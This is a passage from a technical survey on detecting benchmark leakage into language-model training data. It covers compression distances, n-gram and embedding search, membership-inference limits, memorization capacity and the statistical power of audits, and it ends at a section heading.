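The best-known measure of this type is the normalized compression distance (NCD), which works well for two texts of similar length. A test item is usually much shorter than a training document, so a one-sided version of the measure suits that case better.

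### Deriving NCD

*Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) starts from Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can also read y. If y contains x, K(x|y) is small, because the program only has to give x's position and length in y.

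K(x|y) alone is a poor distance because it depends on the direction. A tiny program can turn a long text into an empty one, but the reverse takes a program about as long as the compressed text. Vitányi and colleagues therefore use the larger of the two directions, max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}. They also scale it by size, since a difference of 1,000 bits is small between two texts of a million bits and huge between two texts of 1,000 bits. The result is the normalized information distance:

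NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance runs from 0 for texts with the same information to 1 for texts with nothing in common. It depends on K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a text. No program can compute K in general, because proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one, including some that may never stop running.

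A real compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), but it has no direct counterpart for K(x|y). The next step is therefore to remove the conditional terms. Apart from a small logarithmic error, the shortest description of both texts together consists of a description of one plus whatever the other adds:

K(xy) = K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y)

So K(y|x) is K(xy) − K(x), and K(x|y) is K(xy) − K(y). The larger of these is the one that subtracts the smaller complexity, K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}. Replacing K with C, the size in bytes after compression, gives the formula for NCD:

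NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two copies of an article compress to 3,000 bytes each and to 3,050 bytes when joined. Their normalized compression distance (NCD) is (3,050 − 3,000)/3,000, or about 0.02. Two unrelated articles of the same size might compress to 5,950 bytes when joined, for an NCD of about 0.98.

NCD behaves like a proper distance only if the compressor meets four conditions, at least approximately:

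- C(xx) = C(x), and an empty text takes no space
- C(xy) ≥ C(x)
- C(xy) = C(yx)
- C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz)

The first condition matters most for leakage, since it means that a second copy of a text adds almost nothing to the compressed size. Vitányi and colleagues report informal experiments in which the compressor PPMZ came closest to meeting the conditions and gzip did less well. The third condition, that the order of the texts makes no difference, also fails to some extent in practice. *Evaluating the Impact of Information Distortion on Normalized Compression Distance* (Granados, Cebrián and colleagues, 2007) uses a version of the formula that compresses the pair in both orders and takes the larger increase.

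### Short items and long documents

Suppose a test item x compresses to 150 bytes and a training document y to 9,000. Compressed together, they take 9,010 bytes if the document contains the item and 9,140 if it doesn't. NCD is then 0.984 with the item and 0.999 without it, a very small difference for a complete verbatim copy.

The reason is that NCD uses the more expensive direction. Even if the document contains the whole item, the item contains almost nothing of the document, so reconstructing the document from the item remains expensive. If adding the item cost no bytes at all, NCD would still be 0.983. An auditor only needs to know how much the item costs once the compressor has seen the document:

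one-sided measure = (C(yx) − C(y)) / C(x)

This gives 10/150 = 0.07 if the document contains the item and 140/150 = 0.93 if it doesn't. The result is roughly the share of the item that is missing from the document.

NCD can also rank documents in the wrong order. The last row of this table adds a short document that compresses to 600 bytes and shares only some stock exam phrases with the item.

| Document | C(y) | C(yx) | NCD | One-sided measure |
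|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, contains the item | 9,000 | 9,010 | 0.984 | 0.07 |
| Long, does not contain it | 9,000 | 9,140 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Short, shares stock phrases | 600 | 720 | 0.950 | 0.80 |

The short document is closest to the item by NCD, although only the first document contains the item. Compressing the item and document together saves 140 bytes for the first document and 30 for the short one, but NCD divides the saving by the size of the document, which favours short documents. The one-sided measure divides the saving by the size of the item, which is the same in every row.

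In *Analysis and Study on Text Representation to Improve the Accuracy*, a thesis on NCD, Granados Fontecha (2012) notes that compression distances often do badly when the two objects differ greatly in size. The thesis's document search engine therefore compares the query with passages instead of whole documents. Using passages of equal size also removes the ranking problem. Hurwitz and colleagues prove in their 2026 survey that if all the candidates have the same compressed size, the one with the lowest NCD also adds the fewest bytes.

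### Window size and fixed overhead

Gzip can only refer back 32 kilobytes, so it can match the item only to a copy within that distance. At the usual compression rate for English, the 9,000-byte document was about 22,000 to 27,000 bytes long before compression, which is within the limit. In a document twice as long, a copy near the beginning would be out of range and the item would again add about 140 bytes, so the auditor would miss a verbatim leak. Compressors with a longer range avoid this problem. Vitányi and colleagues give a limit of 450 kilobytes for bzip2 and none for PPMZ. Another solution is to cut documents into passages that overlap by at least the length of the item, so that at least one passage contains the whole copy.

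Short texts cause a different problem, because compressors add a fixed number of bytes to every file. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) reports that lzma made short news and encyclopedia texts 7% and 11.5% larger on average, while gzip reduced them only to 78.5% and 82.4% of their original size.

In the one-sided measure, the fixed bytes cancel in the numerator because C(yx) and C(y) both include them, but they remain in the denominator, C(x). If 10 of an item's 150 compressed bytes are overhead, an item that shares nothing with the document scores 140/150 instead of 1. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the compressed size of an empty file from C(x). No correction helps with an item that has little content, though. A ten-word question made of common phrases can be partly assembled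 from pieces of a long document that never contained the question.

### Searching a whole corpus

Both measures compare one item with one document. A benchmark of 1,000 items and a corpus of a billion documents would require a trillion comparisons, which would take more than three years at 10,000 per second. Much of this work is repetitive, because the compressor is in the same state after reading a document whichever item follows. Hurwitz and colleagues point out in the survey that a program could save and reuse that state, but it would still have to encode every item after every document.

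The survey also describes a faster relative of NCD, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance. It breaks each text once into the set of substrings that a compressor would store, then compares the sets. The distance is 1 minus the number of shared substrings divided by the number of distinct substrings in the two sets combined. Length is a problem here too, because an item with 100 substrings, all of them among a document's 5,000, has a distance of 0.98. Dividing the number of shared substrings by the item's 100 would solve this, but would make the measure very close to ordinary n-gram overlap.

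An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters, and n-gram overlap is the standard way to look for leakage in a corpus. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical check, run on the open pretraining dataset it presents. The developers convert the benchmark text to lower case, remove very common words and collect every run of 13 words from the test questions. They discard boilerplate, exam instructions and any run that also occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, then scan the dataset for the remaining runs.

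A compressor tolerates small edits better than an n-gram check does. Suppose someone changes every tenth word of a 40-word question. No run of 13 words survives, so a 13-gram check finds nothing. A compressor can still copy four runs of nine words and has to encode only the four new words, so the one-sided measure would probably stay low. However, short matches that aren't evidence of leakage, such as exam instructions, also lower the measure, whereas the n-gram check filters them out.

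Exact search is much faster than computing compression distances, because an index avoids scanning the corpus for each test item. Xu and colleagues indexed their 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string then took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. The index is a compressed copy of the text, at 44% of the original size. For a large corpus, a compression distance is therefore more practical as a second step, applied to the few documents that a faster search has found.

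### Reworded items

Gzip can't match questions by meaning. "Which organ pumps blood around the body?" and "What keeps a person's circulation going?" have the same answer but share almost no strings, so the one-sided measure would be close to 1.

Granados and colleagues tested how word changes affect NCD by using it to group fourteen classic books by author. When they replaced words with random characters, the grouping got worse. When they replaced the most frequent English words with asterisks, the grouping stayed about as good, and it improved slightly when they masked the words that make up 80 to 90% of ordinary English usage. Granados Fontecha found that the same masking also improved document search. An auditor could try this before compressing, since words like "the" and "of" create matches between unrelated texts. Masking would not help with a question whose important words have changed.

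Some newer search tools allow for such changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a vector, so that words with related meanings are close together. The program looks up variants of the first word of a query, drops those that don't occur in the corpus to keep the number manageable, then extends the rest by another word and repeats. It also allows for added and missing words. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of its searches took less than 0.28 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues report that it found benchmark leakage that exact search had missed. Because it keeps to the word order of the query, it may miss a completely restructured question.

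Embedding search goes further by representing a whole text as one vector and ignoring word order. Spiesberger and colleagues used it on the training data of Olmo 3. They retrieved the texts most similar to each benchmark item, then had a language model judge a sample of the matches, because similar vectors often indicate only a similar topic. For ZebraLogic, the search found exact duplicates and a few reworded items, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. A one-sided compression measure could pick out the verbatim copies among such matches with little compute, but a human or a language model would still need to judge the reworded ones.

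### Evidence from related uses

No published study appears to have tested NCD on benchmark leakage, whether planted or already known. The survey by Hurwitz and colleagues covers uses in text classification, malware detection, DNA analysis and anomaly detection, but not leakage detection. The case for using NCD here therefore rests on how compressors work and on results from related tasks.

Plagiarism detection is the closest of these, because it also involves looking for copies that someone may have altered. Vitányi and colleagues describe SID, a system that compares students' Java programs. It converts each program into a sequence of tokens, then estimates a distance related to NCD that adds the values for the two directions instead of taking the larger. Field experiments suggested that SID was competitive with other systems and harder to fool by inserting irrelevant code, although Vitányi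 and colleagues caution that such systems are difficult to evaluate. SID's compressor avoids two of gzip's main weaknesses because it has no window limit and can use approximate repetitions. Two solutions to the same assignment also tend to have similar lengths, unlike a test question and a web page.

*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) re-examined a method that classifies a text by finding the training texts with the smallest gzip-based NCD to it. In one dataset, DengueFilipino, the training and test texts appeared to be identical, presumably because of a loading error. Every test text should then have had a training text at a distance close to 0, so checking the smallest distances could have exposed the leakage. This is an easy case because the copies were complete and of equal length.

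In *ZIP-FIT*, Obbad, Mlauzi and colleagues (2024) used gzip distances to choose training data for a target task. They scored each candidate text as 1 minus its average NCD to all the examples of the task, then fine-tuned models on the texts with the highest scores. In an experiment on translating mathematical statements into a formal language, datasets with higher scores led to a lower loss on the test set, and the score explained 90% of the variation in loss for GPT-2 and 75% for Mistral 7B. In further experiments, which also included code generation, models trained on the selected texts reached their lowest loss faster than models trained on texts chosen by an n-gram method or an embedding method.

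These results show that gzip distances can identify text that helps a model on a given test. That text could be leaked questions or legitimate practice material, and the experiments don't separate the two. Averaging the distances is also wrong for an audit, because one copied question barely changes the score. With 100 test questions, a training text that copies one of them (NCD 0.1) and is unrelated to the other 99 (NCD 0.9) scores 0.108, compared with 0.100 for a text that copies none. An auditor should look at the smallest distance instead. Obbad and colleagues also warn that gzip may miss similarities in meaning where paraphrasing is important.

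A language model compresses text much better than gzip and can recognize related words, but it did not consistently classify texts more accurately in 2024 experiments by Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff. In their approach, which they called neural NCD, they compressed texts from three collections with RWKV, a small language model with 169 million parameters, then classified each test text by the labels of its nearest neighbours. RWKV compressed the news texts of AG News and the encyclopedia texts of DBpedia to 24.8% of their original size, about a third of the size gzip produced. It classified more accurately than gzip on AG News, about equally well on the newsgroup posts of 20News, and less accurately on DBpedia. GPT-2 and another small model, OPT, showed the same pattern on AG News and DBpedia. The compressor lzma made the short texts larger but classified them about as well as gzip.

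A compressor that does better on single texts doesn't necessarily give a better distance, because the distance depends on how well it uses one text to encode the other. The survey suggests that a language model's predictions are less reliable on two unrelated texts joined together, because the result looks unlike anything the model has trained on. Neural NCD might still do well at finding copies, which is a different task from classifying texts by topic.

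Using a language model as the compressor in a leakage audit would add two difficulties. The model predicts a chemistry question better when given any chemistry document first, so the one-sided measure could fall even if the document contains no copy of the question. And if the model was trained on the test item, it can already encode the item in few bits, so the document can shorten the encoding only slightly. Gzip has neither problem, because it starts every comparison with no information about the subject or the benchmark.

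## The assumptions behind inferring leakage from a short code

The scores that an auditor computes by querying a model all rely on the inference that if the model encodes an item in surprisingly few bits, it probably trained on that item. For a single item, a theorem gives the conditions under which this inference is valid. Ordinary test questions don't meet those conditions, because nobody knows the probability distribution they come from. An auditor can instead combine weak evidence from many items, but may need more items than the benchmark contains.

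### A limit on lucky compression

Suppose that a text x comes from a known probability distribution P, and that a model M has had no contact with x. The ideal code for P takes L_P(x) = −log₂ P(x) bits. M may still encode x in fewer bits by luck, but the no-hypercompression inequality limits how often this can happen:

Pr[L_P(x) − L_M(x) ≥ k] ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

The proof takes two lines. Let A be the set of texts on which M saves at least k bits, which means that P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ · P_M(x) for every x in A. Summing over the texts in A gives:

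Pr(A) = Σ P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ · Σ P_M(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

The last step holds because the model's probabilities sum to at most 1. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, calls the result an easy consequence of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Here the quantity is P_M(x)/P(x), and its average under P is at most 1.

*A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (Bloem and de Rooij, 2018) explains the inequality by counting. There are 2ⁿ codewords of n bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of n − k bits. If all the texts are equally likely, at most one in 2ᵏ can therefore have a codeword that is k bits shorter. A saving of 10 bits has a probability below one in a thousand, and 20 bits below one in a million.

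The 40-token question in the earlier example took 120 bits at perplexity 8 and 40 bits at perplexity 2, a saving of 80 bits. If its code length under P were 120 bits, a model that was not trained on the question would have a chance of less than one in 10²⁴ of saving that much. Testing many questions weakens the evidence only slightly. With 1,000 questions, the probability that at least one shows a saving of k bits by chance is at most 1,000 times as high as for a single question, and requiring ten more bits of saving offsets this increase.

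The inequality also requires that M does not depend on x. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the extreme case of a code designed after seeing a sequence, which can represent that sequence by the single digit 1. Training on a test item is a milder version of this, since it adjusts the code to a text already seen. An auditor therefore takes a very large saving as evidence that M did depend on x.

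However, a large saving only shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes an experiment by Ryabko and Monarev, who used compressors such as zip on the output of standard random number generators. Here P was the distribution of fair coin flips, which truly random bits follow exactly. Zip compressed the output substantially, so the bits could not have been random. The compressor had not seen the bits before, so the false assumption was P. An auditor of a language model wants to draw the opposite conclusion, that P is right and the model saw the text, and needs to know P to do so.

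### Why zlib or a smaller model can't replace P

An auditor can easily compute code lengths with zlib or a small language model, but substituting them for L_P invalidates the inequality. Averaged over texts from P, no code is shorter than P's own, so a substitute usually makes the audited model's saving look larger than it is. Bloem and de Rooij require a lower bound on the code length under P when that length can't be computed, so that any error understates the saving.

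Suppose a good language model encodes an ordinary unseen question in 120 bits and zlib needs 1,200. With zlib in place of P, the inequality would put the model's chance of doing this well without having seen the question at no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁸⁰. Almost any other question in fluent English would give a similarly tiny number, because the model can use grammar and common facts to shorten its code and zlib can't. Using a smaller language model in place of P reduces the error but doesn't remove it. A slightly better model can save 20 bits on an unseen 40-token question, and the inequality would wrongly treat that saving as a one-in-a-million event.

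Bloem and de Rooij warn of the same error in the search for patterns in networks. A code designed around one pattern might compress every network better than the comparison code does, only because it stores connections more efficiently. They therefore use the comparison code for everything except the pattern, so that any saving must come from the pattern. The equivalent in a leakage audit would be a second model trained identically except without the test item. For a commercial model, only the developer could train it, and this would require another full training run.

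Comparing the item with others that the model has certainly not seen doesn't solve the problem either. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose that a model trained without a certain item would still have a low loss on it in half of all training runs, while every other unseen item always has a high loss. An auditor who tests the other items finds no false positives and concludes that a low loss is strong evidence that the model was trained on an item, even though the false-positive rate for this item is 50%.

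Publishing a text can affect what a model learns even if the text isn't in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of the books would still predict the published version better than the Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Similarly, a blog post about a benchmark could make its questions more predictable without quoting them. The questions' code lengths alone wouldn't distinguish this indirect influence from training on the questions themselves.

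### Random strings with a known distribution

P is known if someone chose the text at random. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. All 10⁹ numbers are equally likely, so the ideal code takes 29.9 bits. If a model encodes the number in 10 bits given the text around it, the probability of doing so by luck is about one in a million.

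Zhang and colleagues use a version of this test that works with any score. The auditor computes the model's loss on every possible string, or on a large random sample, and finds the rank of the published one. If the model was never exposed to the string, each rank is equally likely apart from ties. The published string therefore has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the best 1%, whatever the model's abilities. Because the auditor knows how the string was chosen, the test doesn't require retraining the model.

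The test requires that the choice was uniformly random and had no influence on other texts in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a web page probably meets this condition, since people are unlikely to read it or quote it. A benchmark's creators could add such a string before release, but not once the benchmark is online. The string can only reveal exposure to a document that contains it, so the test would miss a copy of the questions without it.

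Zhang and colleagues conclude that no membership inference method can give convincing evidence that a production model was trained on a piece of ordinary text, because nobody can determine the method's false-positive rate. Their standard is the one needed for proof, for example in court, and weaker evidence can still help someone decide whether to trust a benchmark score. But their conclusion does mean that the tiny probabilities in the inequality don't carry over to real test questions.

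### Memorization and generalization in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use code lengths to separate what a model has memorized about a particular text from what it has learned about text in general. One example is a training text containing a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and its 31-digit answer. If the digits were unpredictable, encoding them would take about 103 bits. A model that can calculate the answer needs far fewer bits, even if it was never trained on this text, so it would be wrong to count the whole reduction as memorization.

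They define the memorization of a text as the number of bits that the audited model saves for someone who already has a reference model R:

memorization of x = L_R(x) − min{L_R(x), L_M(x)}

The definition comes from Kolmogorov complexity, and the researchers estimate each term from the models' probabilities. The result equals the bits-saved score described earlier, except that negative values become zero. For item A, it is again 90 bits. If R can also calculate 2¹⁰⁰, the saving on the digits disappears.

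The definition turns the problem of P into one of choosing the reference model R. In their experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger collection that included the audited model's training data. One had the same number of parameters as the audited model, and another was the best-performing model they had, which could be much larger. Such strong reference models reduce false alarms, but they can hide the audited model's memorization of texts that they have also memorized. An auditor of a leading commercial model usually has only weaker models to compare it with.

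Morris and colleagues also found that a model can reproduce a text without having memorized it. They gave models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token sequence and checked whether they continued it exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence. As the training sets grew, the completion rate fell until it was almost the same as for sequences the models had never seen, so the remaining successes were due to generalization. Conversely, in some models, loss separated seen from unseen texts almost perfectly although the models couldn't complete any of the seen ones.

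### How much a model can store

The same definition can be used to measure how much a model can memorize in total. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters, using the GPT-2 architecture, on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to generalize from, and their distribution is known exactly, so the true P can serve as the reference.

Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. A dataset of 10,000 sequences contains 7.04 million bits. If a trained model can encode it in 5 million bits, the weights must hold the other 2.04 million. The researchers trained each model on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps at 2,048 sequences per step, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total number of memorized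 bits stopped rising, and the researchers took the maximum as the model's capacity.

Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 3.83 for models trained in float32, a 32-bit format. Doubling the bits used to store each parameter therefore increased capacity by only 9%. Individual bfloat16 models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. These values are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. When Morris and colleagues varied the sequence length or vocabulary size, a capacity of 3.64 bits per parameter predicted the total amount memorized with an average error of less than 2%.

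### A quarter of a bit per item

A modern language model trains on far more text than it could memorize. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

capacity = 7 × 10⁹ × 3.51 ≈ 24.6 billion bits

capacity per token = 24.6 × 10⁹ / 10¹³ ≈ 0.0025 bits

capacity per 100-token item ≈ 0.25 bits

The float32 figure gives 0.27 bits. For a real model that Morris and colleagues mention, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the bfloat16 figure gives 0.19 bits. Savings this small are far too small to detect in a single item, because even if P were known perfectly, a model that had never seen the item could save 0.25 bits with a probability of up to 84%.

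The calculation extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, and it assumes that the model uses its whole capacity to memorize individual texts. Real models also use their weights for grammar, facts and skills. In the experiments with real text, memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model was roughly full, then fell as the model replaced details of individual texts with more general patterns. The small models were also trained on most of their datasets many times, whereas large models are trained on most of their text only once. An estimate of 0.25 bits is therefore probably too high for an average item.

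Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing membership inference directly. They fitted a curve that predicts how well loss separates seen from unseen texts, based on model and dataset size. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were seen with the share of seen texts that were flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 in their tests, and the curve predicts the same score for models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model in the calculation has about 1,400.

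To check the curve, they trained models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets chosen to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The larger model scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and the smaller one 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. The curve was off by up to 0.09 in the middle but by no more than 0.03 at either end. The low end, near random guessing, is the one that matters for large models. The curve applies to average texts and to raw loss, one of the weaker scores.

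However, a benchmark item need not be average. Storing 80 bits about each of 1,000 questions would take 80,000 bits, about three millionths of the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity. But the model's total capacity limits how many texts can leave a strong trace. If the training data were 100 billion distinct items of 100 tokens each, the model could store 20 bits or more about at most 1.2% of them. Whether a test question is among these depends on how it differs from the rest of the training data.

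Repetition is one such difference. If a question has hundreds of copies online, the model has hundreds of opportunities to learn it but has to store the text only once. Even a single copy clearly lowered the loss in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with the MATH test set, but their models were very small.

How much a model memorizes a text also depends on how rare its words are. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English web text than it could memorize, after removing all duplicates. The texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Of the 20 most memorized, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. A question that contains an invented name or an odd string of symbols should therefore be memorized more strongly than one in plain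 English.

The third difference is when the model saw the item. The capacity calculation treats all 10 trillion tokens alike, but a model has had less time to overwrite what it learned near the end of training. Fine-tuning comes last and uses much smaller datasets, so questions that leak into fine-tuning data should be easier to detect. Morris and colleagues didn't vary the order of the data in their experiments, so they didn't test this.

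### Pooling weak evidence across a benchmark

An auditor can detect that part of a benchmark leaked without identifying the leaked questions, because a small shift in each leaked item's score can add up to a clear shift in the average. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate the limits of this approach in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, assuming that a fraction a of the benchmark's items was in the training data and that the auditor measures m independent items.

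Let P₀ be the distribution of the auditor's measurement y for unseen items, and P₁ the distribution for seen items. The measurement can be a single score, such as perplexity, or everything the auditor records about the item. For a random item from the benchmark, the distribution is the mixture (1 − a)P₀ + aP₁. The separability r measures how different seen and unseen items look:

r² = average of (P₁(y)/P₀(y) − 1)² over unseen items

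If seen and unseen items give the same measurements, r is 0 and no audit can work. For one item, the likelihood ratio between a leaky and a clean benchmark is:

Λ(y) = 1 + a · (P₁(y)/P₀(y) − 1)

The term in brackets averages 0 over unseen items, and its square averages r², so the average of Λ² is 1 + a²r². For m independent items the ratios multiply, and so do these averages, which gives (1 + a²r²)ᵐ.

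This number limits every possible test. A test's power is the probability that it detects a leak that exists. The difference between its power and its false-positive rate can't exceed half the average distance of the combined likelihood ratio from 1. That distance is in turn at most the square root of the ratio's average square minus 1. The result is:

power ≤ false-positive rate + ½ · √((1 + a²r²)ᵐ − 1)

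When the signal is weak, the last term is approximately ½ · a · r · √m, so power depends on the product of the leaked fraction, the separability and the square root of the number of items. If the leaked fraction is half as large, the auditor needs four times as many items for the same power.

For example, suppose 5% of a benchmark leaked, r is 0.5 and the auditor measures 200 items. The last term is then 0.18, so at a false-positive rate of 5%, no test based on these measurements can detect the leak more than 23% of the time.

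Statisticians had already worked out when a small share of unusual observations in a large sample is detectable, so Shihab and colleagues don't claim the square-root law as new. Their contribution is to apply it to leakage audits, with a separability that can be estimated from examples. They also warn that a model's capacity doesn't by itself limit r. A model with little capacity per training token can still have memorized a particular benchmark, as the 80,000-bit example shows.

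The derivation requires independent items, so ten paraphrases of one question, or ten answers to it, count as a single measurement. The derivation also assumes that the leaked items don't change the model's behaviour on the others. If training on half of a chemistry benchmark makes the other half easier to predict, the unseen items no longer follow P₀.

### How many items an audit needs

Auditors rarely know the full distributions P₀ and P₁, but they can measure how well a particular score separates seen from unseen items. Shihab and colleagues define e as the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. They prove that e never exceeds r. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an e of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and an e of 1 to about 0.76.

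If a fraction a of the items leaked, the average score of the benchmark shifts by a · e standard deviations of a single item. The average of m items varies less than a single score does, by a factor of √m, so the shift is a · e · √m standard deviations of the average. To keep false positives at 5%, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations from the clean average. To detect the leak 80% of the time, the shift must go beyond the threshold by another 0.84. The total is about 2.486, which gives the formula:

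m ≈ (2.486 / (a · e))²

With a = 0.1 and e = 0.5, this is (2.486/0.05)², or about 2,470 items. If only 5% of the benchmark leaked, the auditor needs about 9,900. Turning the formula round gives the smallest leaked fraction that an audit of a given size can detect 80% of the time:

| Score separation e | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | not detectable | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
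| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

An audit of 1,000 questions with e = 0.5 would probably miss a leak of 50 or even 100 of them. If it finds nothing, the benchmark could be clean or the audit could be too small to detect a leak.

The table assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. In practice the auditor estimates it from n₀ unseen items, so m in the formula becomes an effective number, 1/(1/m + 1/n₀), which is always smaller than n₀. With 250 clean items and e = 0.5, the auditor could not reliably detect a leaked fraction below about 31%, even with unlimited benchmark questions.

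### When the formula falls short

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on models while controlling which texts the models saw. For each test, they randomly split 1,400 texts from either Wikipedia or news stories into halves, then continued training a small model on one half, with four copies of each text. Six models of 70 to 410 million parameters and two text collections gave 12 test settings. The researchers counted only nine as valid, because in those a blind baseline, which uses only the text, could not reliably tell the halves apart.

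For each setting, they used one set of texts to choose the best of five scores, including the zlib ratio and Min-K%, and to estimate e. They then calculated how many items would give 80% power if a fifth of the items had been seen, and ran 200 trial audits of that size on other texts. Each audit used a permutation test, which mixes the audited scores with those of items known to be unseen, randomly reassigns them to the two groups 199 times, and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones.

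The formula's budgets were too small in all nine settings. They ranged from 14 to 72 items and gave a power of 61 to 74% in eight settings and 1% in the ninth. In those eight settings, the budget was 54 to 86% of the number of items the audit needed.

In an earlier round with three settings, Shihab and colleagues recalculated the predictions with the value of e from the audited texts. The predictions were still wrong by up to 21 percentage points, so a poor estimate of e doesn't explain most of the error. The more likely cause is that the formula assumes the average score follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items. If an audit has 14 items and a fifth of them leaked, the whole signal comes from about three items. The permutation test was also stricter than its nominal 5% in that round, and the researchers did not test the two causes separately.

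The seen texts in these settings had e between about 1.7 and 3.5, which made them much easier to detect than most leaked questions would be. This is also why the budgets were so small. An audit with e = 0.5 needs hundreds or thousands of items, and a bell curve should be a better approximation at that size. In a separate planted-leakage experiment with budgets of 208 to 371 items, the formula came within a factor of two of the number needed.

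Shihab and colleagues replaced the formula with a simulation. Their planner draws scores at random from known seen and unseen items, builds simulated audits with the chosen leaked fraction, and runs the actual permutation test on each. It looks for the smallest number of items that gives 80% power even when the sample of known items is somewhat unlucky. It then checks that number on a second set of known items and, if necessary, increases it by half or doubles it.

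The planner gave budgets of 30 to 120 items in eight of the nine settings. Power was at least 80% in six of them and about 79% in the other two, which is too close to the target to count as a failure. These budgets were one to two times as large as necessary. In the ninth setting, the planner returned no budget because it found none adequate. The formula had recommended 22 items there, which gave 1% power.

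The planner needs some items that the audited model has certainly seen and others that it certainly hasn't, and both sets must resemble the benchmark. An outside auditor of a closed model generally has no such items. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this auditor can't determine either e or the leaked fraction without further assumptions.

### A lower bound on the leaked fraction

Detecting a leak doesn't reveal its size, so Shihab and colleagues also constructed a certificate, a number that the true leaked fraction exceeds or equals with 95% confidence. It uses a score between 0 and 1. If the benchmark's average score is 0.02 above that of known unseen items, and known seen items are 0.2 above them, the leaked fraction is about 0.02/0.2, or 10%. To allow for chance, the certificate reduces the first difference and increases the second by a margin for each sample:

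margin for n items = √(ln(120) / (2n))

The certificate makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. It stays valid even if the score ranks seen items as less suspicious than unseen ones, in which case it gives a lower bound of 0.

The margins are too wide for ordinary audits. With 512 benchmark items and 250 unseen items, they total 0.068 + 0.098 = 0.166. In the researchers' tests at this size, the average scores of seen and unseen items differed by 0.11 to 0.26, so a leak of 20% would shift the benchmark's average by at most 0.052, far less than the margins. The certificate never exceeded 0 in any of their experiments, so the fact that it never overstated a leak means little. To certify a leak of 10% with the same scores, an auditor would need 14,000 to 79,000 benchmark items and as many known unseen items.

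## Tests on models whose training data are known

To measure how well a score separates seen from unseen texts, researchers need examples of both. Seen texts are easy to find if the developer has published the training data. Unseen texts are harder to choose, because they should differ from the seen ones only in that the model didn't train on them. In many early tests they also differed in other ways, which made the scores look far better than they are.

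### Old text against new text

The best-known early test set is WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced in 2023 in the same paper as Min-K%. It contains excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 count as seen and pages from 2023 onwards as unseen. Since most developers use Wikipedia, a model that finished training between those dates has probably trained on the old pages, and it can't have trained on the new ones. WikiMIA therefore works even for models whose training data are private.

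The first results were encouraging. *SoK*, a review of the field by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), reports that Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B. On BookMIA, a similar set of excerpts from older and newer books, it reached 0.88 with GPT-3. Within about a year, researchers had proposed at least ten more methods and tested them on WikiMIA or on other sets that compared old texts with new ones.

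WikiMIA can't show whether a model's low perplexity on old pages comes from training on those pages or from their age. A page about an event in 2023 mentions people, products and dates that don't appear in a 2022 model's training data, so it is hard for the model to predict. A page about an event in 2014 is easier, even if the model learned about the event from newspapers and was never trained on the Wikipedia page. This systematic difference between old and new pages is a distribution shift, and it would exist even if the model had been trained on neither group.

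### Guessing without the model

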